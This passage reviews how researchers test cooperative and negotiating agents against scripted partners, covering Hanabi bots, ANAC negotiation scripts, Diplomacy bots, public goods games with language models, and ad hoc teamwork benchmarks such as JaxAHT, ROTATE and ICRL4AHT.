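Three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play but only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. One participant complained that Other-Play threw away cards after receiving information about them. Some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint as an instruction to discard the fifth card, which a person would be unlikely to guess.

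The study had only 29 participants and large differences between games, so it can't show that the two agents score equally well with people. It does show that an evaluator can't infer from a team's score whether people want to play with the agent again.

A larger experiment with 241 people supports that conclusion. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested SmartBot again, along with a random bot and several learned agents. Some measures from games between AI agents, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents, predicted people's preferences better than the human–AI team's score did. An evaluator can therefore learn something about human preferences from cross-play between programs, even when it doesn't predict their scores with people.

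Researchers still use the 2017 bots as partners for people. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 participants each played two rounds with another person, two with Piers and two with a Rainbow agent, as part of a project to develop questionnaires about teamwork. The Rainbow agent had learned the game by playing with Piers. Such agents were narrow in Canaan and colleagues' experiment, so people's opinions of this one may reflect that training more than they reflect learned agents in general.

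### Rule-based bots as tests for newer agents

Several of these bots, including IGGI, Piers and SmartBot, also appear in the test suite *JaxAHT* (2026). A rule-based bot can expose weaknesses in agents that score almost perfectly with one another. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) used Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the beginner level of a set of conventions written by the H-Group, a group of human players.

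Each language model had two hours to write a Hanabi policy as a computer program and improve it by having it play with copies of itself. In one condition, the model also received a description of the H-Group conventions. The program never played with Will-Hanabi during this time. The table compares some of these programs with two kinds of learned agent, and its last column gives scores in games with bots trained on records of human games.

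| Agent | With own copy | With separately made versions | With Will-Hanabi | With human-trained bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 12.09 | 17.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 19.98 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
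| Claude Fable 5.1, given conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |

The learned agents averaged about 24 with separately trained versions of themselves but only 4 or 5 with Will-Hanabi, which averages 21.05 with a copy of itself. The pattern is the same as with Rainbow in 2020, though the newer agents are much stronger. An evaluator who used only cross-play between separate training runs would have ranked the learned agents above all the language models' programs.

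The models' programs did better with Will-Hanabi even without the description, perhaps because the models already knew the conventions. The four main models earned between 83 and 89 per cent of the available points when tested on their recall of these conventions. The description still helped, however, raising Astra's score by almost 8 points and Fable's by more than 5.

Chirra and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate a model's program while learning through self-play. The version based on Astra's program averaged 24.28 points with a copy of itself and 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, slightly more than Will-Hanabi averages with itself. It also averaged 21.75 with the human-trained bots, so a policy can learn one set of conventions and still be useful to other partners.

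Learning the conventions didn't reliably help the programs themselves with other partners. With the human-trained bots, the description raised Astra's average by less than a point and lowered Fable's by about one. A high score with Will-Hanabi therefore shows that an agent can follow a written agreement that its partner also follows. To test whether the agent can work without an agreement, an evaluator would need partners whose conventions the agent has not been given.

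## Scripted bargainers and background bots in larger games

Hanabi players share one score, but negotiators usually want different deals and agree only that some deal is better than none. Researchers have collected negotiating programs since 2010, when the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began. Many of the entries are available in GENIUS, a software platform that also supplies negotiation scenarios and runs tournaments, so researchers can test a new agent with older ones. NegMAS, a newer platform, offers similar tools in Python.

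In a typical test, two agents bargain over several issues at once, such as the price and delivery date of an order. Each has a private utility function that gives every possible deal a value, usually between 0 and 1. The agents take turns making offers until one accepts or time runs out. If time runs out, both usually get 0.

### Bargaining by the clock

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, proposed several kinds of negotiating script, including one whose demands depend only on the time left. If T is the deadline, the share of its bargaining range that the script has given up by time t is

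F(t) = k + (1 − k)·(t/T)^(1/e).

The constant k is the share the bargainer gives up in its opening offer. Evaluators often set k to 0, which leaves (t/T)^(1/e). *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) used this form to analyse the 2011 competition. Faratin and colleagues wrote β instead of e and also gave an exponential version.

| Time elapsed | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 5 |
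|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 87% |
| 75% | 24% | 75% | 94% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a scripted seller opens at £200 and would accept £100, and a parameter e controls how early it lowers its price. Halfway through the negotiation, it asks for £197 if e is 0.2 and £113 if e is 5. Researchers call scripts with e below 1 Boulware and those with e above 1 conceders.

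### Waiting for a script to give in

The seller's price reaches £100 at the deadline whatever the value of e, so a buyer can refuse to move until then. Baarslag and colleagues tested this with Hardliner, a script that repeats the offer that is best for itself for the whole session. Scripts with e equal to 0.2, 1 and 2 all conceded to it completely. The same tactic works against every script of this kind, so Hardliner doesn't need to probe its partner first. It fails against another Hardliner, because the two never agree and both score 0.

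*AAPPeC* (2015), which applies negotiation to the sale of personal data, cites a 2008 proof that waiting is the dominant strategy for a time-dependent agent if the goods keep their value. If the goods lose value, waiting makes a deal worth less. In the 2011 competition, a deal reached after a fraction t of the session was worth dᵗ times its original value, where d depended on the scenario.

Even a discount that destroys more than half the value by the deadline doesn't stop an agent from profiting by waiting for a script that concedes slowly. Suppose the two sides are dividing a sum of money, and the focal agent can accept the script's current offer at any time. Accepting at time t gets it t^(1/e)·dᵗ of the sum, where d is the discount factor and a higher e means the script concedes sooner. With d = 0.424, the steepest discount in the 2011 final, the agent should still wait until the deadline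 if e is 0.2 or 1. If e is 5, it should accept after 23 per cent of the session, which gets it 0.61 of the sum instead of the 0.42 it would get at the deadline.

A high score against these scripts is therefore weak evidence of good bargaining, but the scripts help show when an agent concedes. Baarslag and colleagues calculated a concession rate, (1 − m)/(1 − y), where m is the lowest value the agent asked for and y is what it would get from its partner's favourite deal. An agent that never concedes scores 0, and one that offers its partner's favourite deal scores 1. They paired each finalist with Hardliner and with the script that concedes at a steady rate (e = 1). They wanted deterministic partners that were easy to understand and gave the agent time to show its behaviour.

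| Agent | Place in 2011 final | Concession rate with steady conceder | Concession rate with Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 1st | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Gahboninho | 2nd | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 3rd | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| TheNegotiator | 5th | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Boulware script (e = 0.2) | did not enter | 0.16 | 1.00 |

HardHeaded and TheNegotiator look almost the same against the steady conceder, but only TheNegotiator gives in completely to Hardliner. An evaluator needs both scripts to tell the two agents apart.

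Among the finalists and the simple scripts, agents that conceded less to the steady conceder generally earned more from it (R² = 0.86). With Hardliner, the relationship was weak and reversed (R² = 0.20), since an agent that refuses to concede gets no deal.

### Whether rankings hold with different opponents

Faratin and colleagues expected Boulware scripts to do best when there was plenty of time to negotiate. In 200 simulated environments, scripts that conceded at a steadier rate earned more on average. The Boulware scripts got good terms in the deals they reached, but reached far fewer of them. The researchers attributed the result to the mix of scripts in the test.

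The 2011 competition produced different rankings in its two rounds. Eighteen agents played the qualifying round, and the best eight went on to the final. Gahboninho won the qualifying round by 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708, but HardHeaded won the final by 0.749 to 0.740. ValueModelAgent fell from third to last. Baarslag and colleagues point out that the final had fewer and tougher opponents and different scenarios, and that teams could revise their agents between rounds.

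The published scores suggest that the scenarios caused most of ValueModelAgent's fall. It did very badly in two of the eight, Energy and Nice or Die. On its average over the other six, it would have come second, with 0.793 to HardHeaded's 0.797. In Nice or Die, the only compromise gives each side 0.3, but ValueModelAgent never accepts a deal worth less than 0.7. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) treats each combination of opponent and scenario as a separate test case, which makes this kind of failure easier to see.

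In *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) studied the effect of the opponents more directly, using 19 agents from the 2022 competition. In each tournament, every pair of agents met 50 times, with a new scenario each time, and agents could remember earlier meetings. Renting ran the tournament many times, then used the results to work out which agent would have won in each of the 524,268 possible groups of two or more agents.

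Every agent won at least one group. ChargingBoul, which had the best average over the full field, won about 179,000 of the 262,143 groups that included it, or 68 per cent. GEAAgent, which came 18th, won about 50. Renting concludes that winning the competition was partly a matter of chance, though the order was far from random. Because the groups only remove opponents from the original field, they don't show what would happen with new kinds of opponent.

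A simple script called MiCRO shows how much the choice of opponents can matter. It ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself and offers the next one only when its partner has just made a new offer. If the partner repeats an old offer, MiCRO does too, so Hardliner gains almost nothing by waiting. MiCRO came tenth on average, but no agent in the field could do better against MiCRO than MiCRO itself, so two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium.

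Renting's scores for each pair help to explain the contrast. Against the ten highest-ranked agents, including copies of themselves, MiCRO and ChargingBoul both average 0.77. Against the other nine, MiCRO averages 0.52 and ChargingBoul 0.72. Renting suggests that MiCRO either fails to exploit weaker opponents or fails to reach agreements with them. The second explanation fits better, because MiCRO scores 0.875 against AgentFish, which almost always reaches a deal, but only 0.104 against ProcrastinAgent, which often doesn't.

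Ranking agents by their own scores also doesn't show how well their partners do. AgentFish ranked 16th with an average score of 0.590, but its partners averaged 0.911, and it had the second-highest joint score. An evaluator interested in cooperation would want to report both measures.

The competition also rewarded agents for learning about their opponents. DreamTeam109Agent came third when it could remember earlier meetings and 17th when Renting erased every agent's memory after each session. A single score from the full tournament would not show how DreamTeam109Agent performs against opponents it has not met.

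Researchers still use these collections. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) tested a new agent with 63 entries from the 2015 to 2018 competitions, and *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes the hand-designed agent that came second in the official 2022 results. But many of the agents are much harder to understand than the concession rule. Renting says that heavy manual design and tuning have made most of the 2022 entries black boxes, although anyone can read their code.

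### Six copies of a bot in Diplomacy

With more than two players, one script can fill several seats. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit can support another power's attack or defence, so players can help one another even in No Press, the version without messages.

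Hobbyists and researchers wrote several bots for this version. According to *Agent Madoff* (2019), DumbBot values each province by factors such as who owns it, how strong the owner is and whether DumbBot's units can reach it. It then adjusts each value for neighbouring provinces and uses the results to plan its moves. Albert estimates how likely orders are to succeed and builds trust and alliances by watching how others play.

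*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used these bots to test DipNet, a neural network trained on human games. In each game, one program played one power and copies of another played the other six.

| One player | Six opponents | Games | Wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | DumbBot | 950 | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| DipNet | Albert | 208 | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| DumbBot | DipNet | 950 | 0.0% | 95.0% |
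| Albert | DipNet | 278 | 5.8% | 81.3% |

With seven players, an equal share of wins would be 14.3 per cent, so DipNet did well against both bots, but its win rate was 46 percentage points higher against one than against the other. All six opponents follow the same rule, so they share any weakness in it.

Because winning doesn't show whether DipNet cooperates well, Paquette and colleagues measured cooperation separately. They counted how often a power's support orders helped a foreign power, and how often that help was needed for the attack or defence to succeed. They compared the original DipNet with a version trained further by playing itself. Each version played 1,000 games in which it controlled all seven powers. The two had similar skill ratings. The original gave 7.4 per cent of its support to foreign powers, and 10.2 per cent of that help was needed. The further-trained version gave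 9.1 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent of that help was needed.

Those games had no bots, so they don't show whether DipNet cooperated with Albert. An evaluator could apply the same two measures to the games with bots. DumbBot would be a poor choice for this, because nothing in *Agent Madoff*'s description of DumbBot suggests that it remembers who has helped it. Albert can form alliances, so the focal agent has a reason to build trust with it.

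The bots soon became a minor part of such tests. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) includes only 25 games against six Alberts, in which its agent averaged 69.3 per cent of the available points. The paper's other tests used learned agents and people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, three human experts said which of several learned agents they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-Low and one chose Diplodocus-High, which one of the other two said they would least like to work with. Experts can notice qualities that a win rate doesn't measure, but researchers can't repeat an expert's judgement exactly, as they can a match with Albert.

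### When most of a group is scripted

The effect of a scripted majority is easy to calculate in a public goods game. Suppose ten players each have 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The organiser triples the pool and divides it equally among the players, so each token contributed returns 0.3 to its owner and 3 to the group. The table shows one round in which nine players are scripts.

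| The nine scripts contribute | Focal agent earns by contributing nothing | Focal agent earns by contributing everything | Share of all tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 0% or 10% |
| Everything | 37 | 30 | 90% or 100% |

The focal agent's own choice changes its payoff by 7 tokens, while the choice of script changes it by 27. A group contribution rate of 90 per cent can look like successful cooperation even if the focal agent has contributed nothing. The agent's payoff is just as misleading, because selfish agents always earn more than cooperative ones when the scripts don't react.

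An evaluator can measure the focal agent's own effect by rerunning the game with a free-rider in its place. The group earns 300 tokens when everyone contributes everything and 280 when the free-rider replaces the agent, so the agent's choice accounts for 20 tokens. The evaluator should also report the agent's contributions separately from the group's.

Scripts that react give the agent more reason to cooperate. Suppose the nine scripts contribute everything in the first round, then contribute the previous round's group average. Over ten rounds, with 10 new tokens per round, an agent that always contributes everything earns 300 tokens and one that never contributes earns 276. The best plan, which earns 313, is to contribute everything for seven rounds and nothing for the last three. Early contributions are worthwhile because each token raises each of the nine scripts' next contributions by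 a tenth of a token, and the effect lasts for several rounds.

### Generous scripts among language models

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put scripts into groups of language models. Their game had ten players, ten rounds and the same tripled pool, but players carried their winnings into the next round. Each group had zero, one or two scripts, which contributed everything they had in every round. The researchers ran 108 sessions with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, for a total of 972 model players, and left the scripts' contributions out of the analysis.

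Without scripts, the share contributed in the baseline condition fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One script almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point a round. A few scripts can therefore change how the other players behave, as well as adding their own contributions.

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had become more altruistic. They asked each model to predict the others' average contribution, then split its own contribution into three parts:

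own contribution = others' actual average + error in the prediction + difference between own contribution and prediction.

With more scripts, the last two parts fell. The researchers concluded that the models had become more pessimistic about the group and were taking advantage of the scripts' high contributions. However, the others' average includes the scripts, so the same pattern could appear without any change in the models' behaviour. Suppose every model always contributes half its tokens. Without scripts, the average of a model's nine partners is 50 per cent. With two scripts, it is 61 per cent. A model that still predicts 50 per cent now looks pessimistic, and one that correctly predicts 61 per cent looks like a free-rider, although both still contribute half. Calculating the average over the other models alone, and asking for separate predictions about them, would avoid the problem.

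The researchers also gave each model one more round with nine supposed strangers and no scripts. Earlier experience with scripts had no significant overall effect on how much the models contributed. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, contributing more if it had played with two scripts and everyone's contributions had been public. Hu and colleagues take the overall result as evidence that the models had not adopted a norm of cooperation. But contributing in a single round could not encourage others to reciprocate, and the models kept only a short summary of their beliefs from the earlier game. An agent that cooperates only when others can respond would also have contributed less, and so might one that had forgotten most of the earlier game.

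Other recent studies of public goods games use groups of only language models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) puts three in each game, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) lets them reward or punish one another. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses groups of ten and multiplies the pool by five. These groups show how models behave together, but they make it harder to tell which player started a collapse in contributions. An evaluator could replace one model at a time with a script that contributes a fixed amount and see whether the collapse still happens.

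## Test suites that mix scripts with trained and human-derived partners

Scripts cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to write down, so some recent test suites also use trained partners, whose habits are not set out in rules, and partners built from records of people playing. These suites test ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent works with unfamiliar teammates toward a shared reward without agreeing on anything beforehand. *JaxAHT*, a software library from September 2026, has mixed rosters of this kind for the games Overcooked, Hanabi and level-based foraging.

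### Foragers, cooks and card players

In level-based foraging, players walk around a grid and collect food. Players standing next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so some items need two players. The library has 12 scripted foragers of three types.

| Type | Rule | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Fixes an order for all the food before the game and keeps to it | Six, such as row by row, or nearest to its starting position first |
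| Greedy | Chooses the next item during the game | Five: closest to itself, closest to its teammate, closest on average to both, lowest level or highest level |
| Entitled | Picks two squares beside an item, waits until its teammate stands on one, then goes to the other and loads | One |

Biswas and colleagues' scripted foragers all led, so an agent that could only follow did well with them. That agent would do well with a Sequential forager but collect nothing with the Entitled one.

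The three scripted cooks for Overcooked have fixed roles. Onion fills pots, Plate puts finished soup on plates and delivers it, and Independent does the whole job. Each has an adjustable probability of leaving what it is carrying on a counter. The focal agent has to deliver soup when paired with Onion and fill the pots when paired with Plate, so an agent that can do only one of these jobs will fail with one of the scripts.

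For Hanabi, the library reuses SmartBot and seven bots from Walton-Rivers and colleagues' collection. People wrote the rules, but a genetic algorithm set their order for one of the bots, Van Den Bergh.

The trained partners come from four algorithms. IPPO trains agents through self-play. The other three (BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi) also reward partners for being hard to play with unless the other player has learned their habits.

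The human-derived cooks are networks trained to imitate recorded games. For foraging, the researchers recruited 180 people to play eight recorded games each and kept 1,299 of the 1,440 games after removing participants who didn't seem to be trying. They then trained a forager to play well while staying close to human habits. The participants had played with the scripts and one trained agent, not with one another, so this forager may partly reflect how people respond to scripts.

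### Scoring a team against its best possible result

*JaxAHT* allows for weak teammates by dividing each team score by the best score that any partner could reach with the same teammate. If u(π, ρ) is the expected team score when agent π plays with teammate ρ, the best-response-normalised return is

N(π, ρ) = u(π, ρ) / b(ρ), where b(ρ) is the largest value of u(π′, ρ) over all possible agents π′.

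An agent that scores 40 points with a teammate gets 0.8 if that teammate's best partner would score 50. An agent that scores 100 points gets only 0.5 if its teammate's best partner would score 200. The first agent scores fewer points but comes closer to the best score possible with its teammate.

Averaging N over the roster also gives more weight to points earned with weaker teammates. A point earned with a teammate whose best score is 50 counts four times as much as a point earned with one whose best score is 200. Without this adjustment, an agent could make up for failing with weak teammates by doing slightly better with strong ones.

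For some of the scripted foragers, researchers know b, the best achievable result, exactly, because a person who can read the rule can also write its ideal partner. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports the best known result for every partner in a similar roster. For all six Sequential foragers, it is 100 per cent of the food, the maximum. It is also 100 per cent for three of the seven trained foragers, but only 62.5 per cent for another, and nobody can tell whether a better partner for that forager exists.

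Overcooked has no known maximum score, so the values of b are only estimates, even for the scripted cooks. Being able to read a script's rule makes it possible to search for its ideal partner, but the search may still be too hard in a complicated kitchen.

### When the best response is not the best

JaxAHT estimated b for the other teammates by training a separate network with each one for 10 million steps. It then paired every teammate with every network and took each teammate's highest score. Even so, agents trained to work with many kinds of partner sometimes scored higher than the supposed best response.

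The researchers think that practice with varied partners taught the general agents skills that helped with difficult teammates. A network that trains with only one such teammate may never find a good way to play, because it rarely earns any reward to learn from.

A check by Wang and colleagues in the Counter Circuit kitchen shows the size of the error. For five of the teammates that had each trained together with a best response, they trained new best responses from scratch with twice the budget. With one teammate, the new networks averaged 149 points, while the original best response had reached 178. With another, the new ones reached 137 and the original 113. Using the lower figure in either case would have made b about 17 per cent too low.

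Underestimating b for a teammate makes every agent look better with that teammate. It can also change which agent ranks first, as in this example with two agents and two teammates. The strong teammate's best possible score is 200. The evaluator first estimates the weak teammate's best possible score at 50, then corrects it to 80.

| | Score with weak teammate | Score with strong teammate | Mean score | Mean N if weak teammate's best is 50 | Mean N if it is 80 |
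|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 100 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 30 | 130 | 80 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Agent A leads as long as the weak teammate's best score is below about 67. Above that, A's 10-point lead with the weak teammate no longer outweighs B's 30-point lead with the strong one.

The JaxAHT researchers raised each b to the highest score that any agent had reached when they compared algorithms. This keeps N at or below 1, but the best possible score could be higher. Published values of N are comparable only if they use the same values of b, and a better agent can raise b and so lower N for agents tested earlier.

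### Separate partners for tuning

Learning algorithms have settings, such as the learning rate, that can greatly affect results. For most pairs of algorithm and task, the JaxAHT researchers tried 140 random combinations of settings. Choosing the best combination by its score with the test partners would have inflated that score. If all 140 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

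They chose the settings with a separate set of partners, used in neither training nor the final test. They then retrained each algorithm with five random seeds and ran the test.

The tuning partners were new individuals, but they came from the same four algorithms as the trained test partners. Two of those algorithms, BRDiv and CoMeDi, were also among the methods being compared, so the agents they produced had practised with partners made in the same way as some of the test partners. The tuning set had no scripts, which makes the scripted partners a stricter test of whether an agent can work with unfamiliar partners. An average over the whole roster does not show how well an agent did with the scripted partners specifically.

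### Checking that the partners differ

JaxAHT checks its teammates for near-copies using a cross-play matrix, with a row for each teammate and a column for each trained best response. If each teammate needs its own response, scores are high on the diagonal, where each teammate plays with the response trained for it, and lower elsewhere. For instance, the best response to Onion would deliver soup, but it would have no soup to deliver if paired with Plate.

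Scores on the diagonals were generally higher, though some groups of similar teammates also did well with one another's best responses. Wang and colleagues used such a matrix to cut from their roster any candidates that scored about as well with other teammates' best responses as with their own.

A low score off the diagonal can be misleading, because a trained best response may fail after a trivial change in its teammate's behaviour. JaxAHT therefore also trained a network to identify each pair of teammate and best response from a record of their play, then plotted each game as a point based on the network's internal representation of it. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the games of different pairs fell in largely separate areas.

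This second check could place two identical teammates in separate areas only because their partners had different habits. The network takes both players' moves as input, and each teammate plays with its own best response.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, avoid the problem by putting policies in identical positions in OvercookedV2 and counting how often they choose different actions. Scripts and trained partners typically differed in more than half of the positions. But two cooks who take different routes to the same pot also count as different, so this measure can exaggerate how much a focal agent would need to adapt. With scripts, an evaluator can avoid some of the guesswork by reading their rules.

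### Whether scripts rank algorithms as other partners do

No algorithm won on all five tasks in *JaxAHT*'s comparison. The strongest overall were ROTATE, the method introduced in the paper of that name, and the older methods FCP and CoMeDi, and each came first on at least one task. (Caroline Wang, one of ROTATE's two lead authors, is also JaxAHT's corresponding author.)

The value of modelling a partner also varied by task. MeLIBA, which builds an internal description of its partner, clearly beat a standard learning agent in both Overcooked kitchens. It did about as well as the standard agent in foraging and much worse in a small version of Hanabi. The researchers suggest that modelling a partner helps most when partners take different roles.

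Some of the variation in results comes from the choice of test partners. The COLE algorithm did best with partners trained by plain self-play, which suggests that it trained with similar partners. It would have scored better overall if the test suite had included more self-play partners.

Wang and colleagues used 9 to 13 test partners per task, and the mix of partner types differed greatly between tasks.

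| Task | Self-play partners | BRDiv partners | Scripts | Best known scores with trained partners | Best known scores with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | 2 | 5 | 6 | 62.5–100% | 100% |
| Cramped Room | 3 | 2 | 4 | 214–262 | 152–202 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3 | 3 | 3 | 283–383 | 285–308 |
| Counter Circuit | 6 | 0 | 5 | 116–213 | 90–153 |
| Coordination Ring | 3 | 3 | 3 | 168–286 | 97–222 |
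| Forced Coordination | 3 | 5 | 1 | 96–226 | 81 |

Scripts make up almost half of the foraging roster but only a ninth of the Forced Coordination roster. An algorithm that does well with scripts therefore gains much more from them in foraging than in Forced Coordination.

The algorithms ranked differently with scripts than with self-play partners. FCP was strong with self-play partners, which resemble those it trains with, but weaker with scripts and BRDiv partners, especially in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit. Minimax Return, which trains with partners that try to lower the team's score, showed the opposite pattern in Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can work alone.

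Wang and colleagues also tested the algorithms with networks that imitate people. In Cramped Room, FCP ranked third of seven algorithms by average score on the main roster but last with the imitator. In Asymmetric Advantages, Minimax Return came first with the imitator, narrowly ahead of ROTATE. In both cases, scores with the scripts predicted results with the imitator better than scores with the self-play partners did. These results are a reason to report scores with scripts separately, although two cases are little evidence and an imitator is only a rough substitute for a person.

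The average can also hide a failure with one partner. In Coordination Ring, ROTATE averaged 116 points and CoMeDi 112, but with their worst partners, ROTATE reached 42 per cent of the best known score and CoMeDi 28 per cent.

### Training with networks, testing with scripts

ROTATE trains an agent by repeatedly creating a new teammate that the agent plays badly with. It measures how badly by regret, which is the best possible score with that teammate minus the agent's score, or b(ρ) − u(π, ρ). Scripts appear only in the test.

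Maximising regret alone can produce useless teammates. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a teammate chooses between X and Y. With X, the team earns 5 whatever the agent does, so regret is zero. With Y, the team earns 1 if the agent chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, so regret is 1 − p if the agent chooses A with probability p. A teammate that maximises regret therefore picks Y, although X is better for everyone.

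The remedy is to also reward the teammate for its best possible score. If that score has weight λ, X is worth 5λ and Y is worth 1 − p + λ, so the teammate prefers X whenever λ is above (1 − p)/4. The full method applies the same idea throughout the game, because otherwise a teammate could seem competent from the starting position but work against its partner once it detected that the partner was unfamiliar.

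Jing and colleagues also reserve scripts for the test, but make the change of partner the main point of their benchmark, ICRL4AHT. They tested models meant to learn from the record of earlier games without any further training. The models learned from games with 80 trained partners, and then met four families of scripted cooks with five versions each:

- Recipe-aware cooks look up the current recipe and follow it, but contribute little on their own.
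- Territory cooks mostly stay in one part of the kitchen.
- Assembly-line cooks specialise in one stage of the work, or switch between stages.
- Utility-greedy cooks score eight possible jobs by value and distance and do the best one.

Two of the models were Algorithm Distillation, which learns to predict an agent's moves as the agent improves, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict an expert's moves. The table compares their average points over six familiar kitchens with those of an agent that moves at random.

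| Scripted partner | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly-line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| **All four** | **8.1** | **7.4** | **7.4** |

The averages depend mainly on the utility-greedy scripts. In four of the six kitchens, both models scored exactly 40 (two soups) with these scripts, and the random agent scored between 35 and 40. The scripts evidently made the soup themselves, so these scores are weak evidence about their partners.

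Jing and colleagues conclude that the models failed to adapt. The models' scores hardly rose over 100 games with the same partner, which supports this conclusion, but the tables give raw points without the best possible score for each script. Both models scored zero with the recipe-aware scripts in four kitchens, which may be a failure to cooperate or may be close to the most anyone could score with a partner that contributes so little. The clearest failure is in a kitchen called test wide, where the models scored −18 and −23 with these scripts and the random agent scored 0. Wrong deliveries lose points there, so the models would have scored higher by doing nothing.

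The unfamiliar scripts were only part of the problem. In familiar kitchens, the models did moderately better with trained partners they had not played with before, but they still barely improved during play.

In their main experiment, Jing and colleagues switched from trained partners to scripts all at once. The benchmark's scripts would also let an evaluator increase the difference between training and test partners step by step and see where the agent's score began to fall. Jing and colleagues defined separate ranges of settings for training and testing within each family, so an agent could practise with assembly-line cooks that fetch ingredients, then meet one that only plates and delivers.

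### A public roster after everyone has tuned to it

JaxAHT releases its test partners along with the trained best responses, so anyone can repeat its results or find out why an agent failed with a particular partner.

The published best responses also make it especially easy to overfit to the roster. A developer could build an agent that identifies its teammate from the roster and then runs the matching network. The agent could score close to 1 with much of the roster and still fail with anyone else. With the six fixed-order foragers, it would hardly need to identify its partner, because following and helping to load works with all of them.

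Developers who never train with the test partners can still overfit to them indirectly. If each research group tries many ideas and publishes the ones that raise the score, the field will select methods by their results with one set of test partners. Tuning with separate partners protects a single comparison from this overfitting, but not a series of comparisons that all use the same test partners.

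A test suite can instead keep its partners private. According to *JaxAHT*, the Hanabi benchmark AH2AC2 makes its human-derived players available only through an evaluation service. This prevents developers from training freely with the players, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them when a result looks odd, and the test depends on somebody running the service.

Scripts allow a compromise because their rules can be public while their settings stay secret. An evaluator could publish the code for the Onion cook, then randomly pick the probability that the cook leaves onions on a counter after developers have submitted their agents. Publishing the settings and random seeds afterwards would let others repeat the test. Canaan and colleagues' method of generating new Hanabi bots has a similar purpose.

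Testing with new settings would catch an agent that had memorised particular partners, but not one that had learned only the published kinds of rule. To catch the second kind of agent, the evaluator would need scripts with new rules, preferably written by someone who had not seen the agents, and would have to replace those scripts once developers had used them for tuning.
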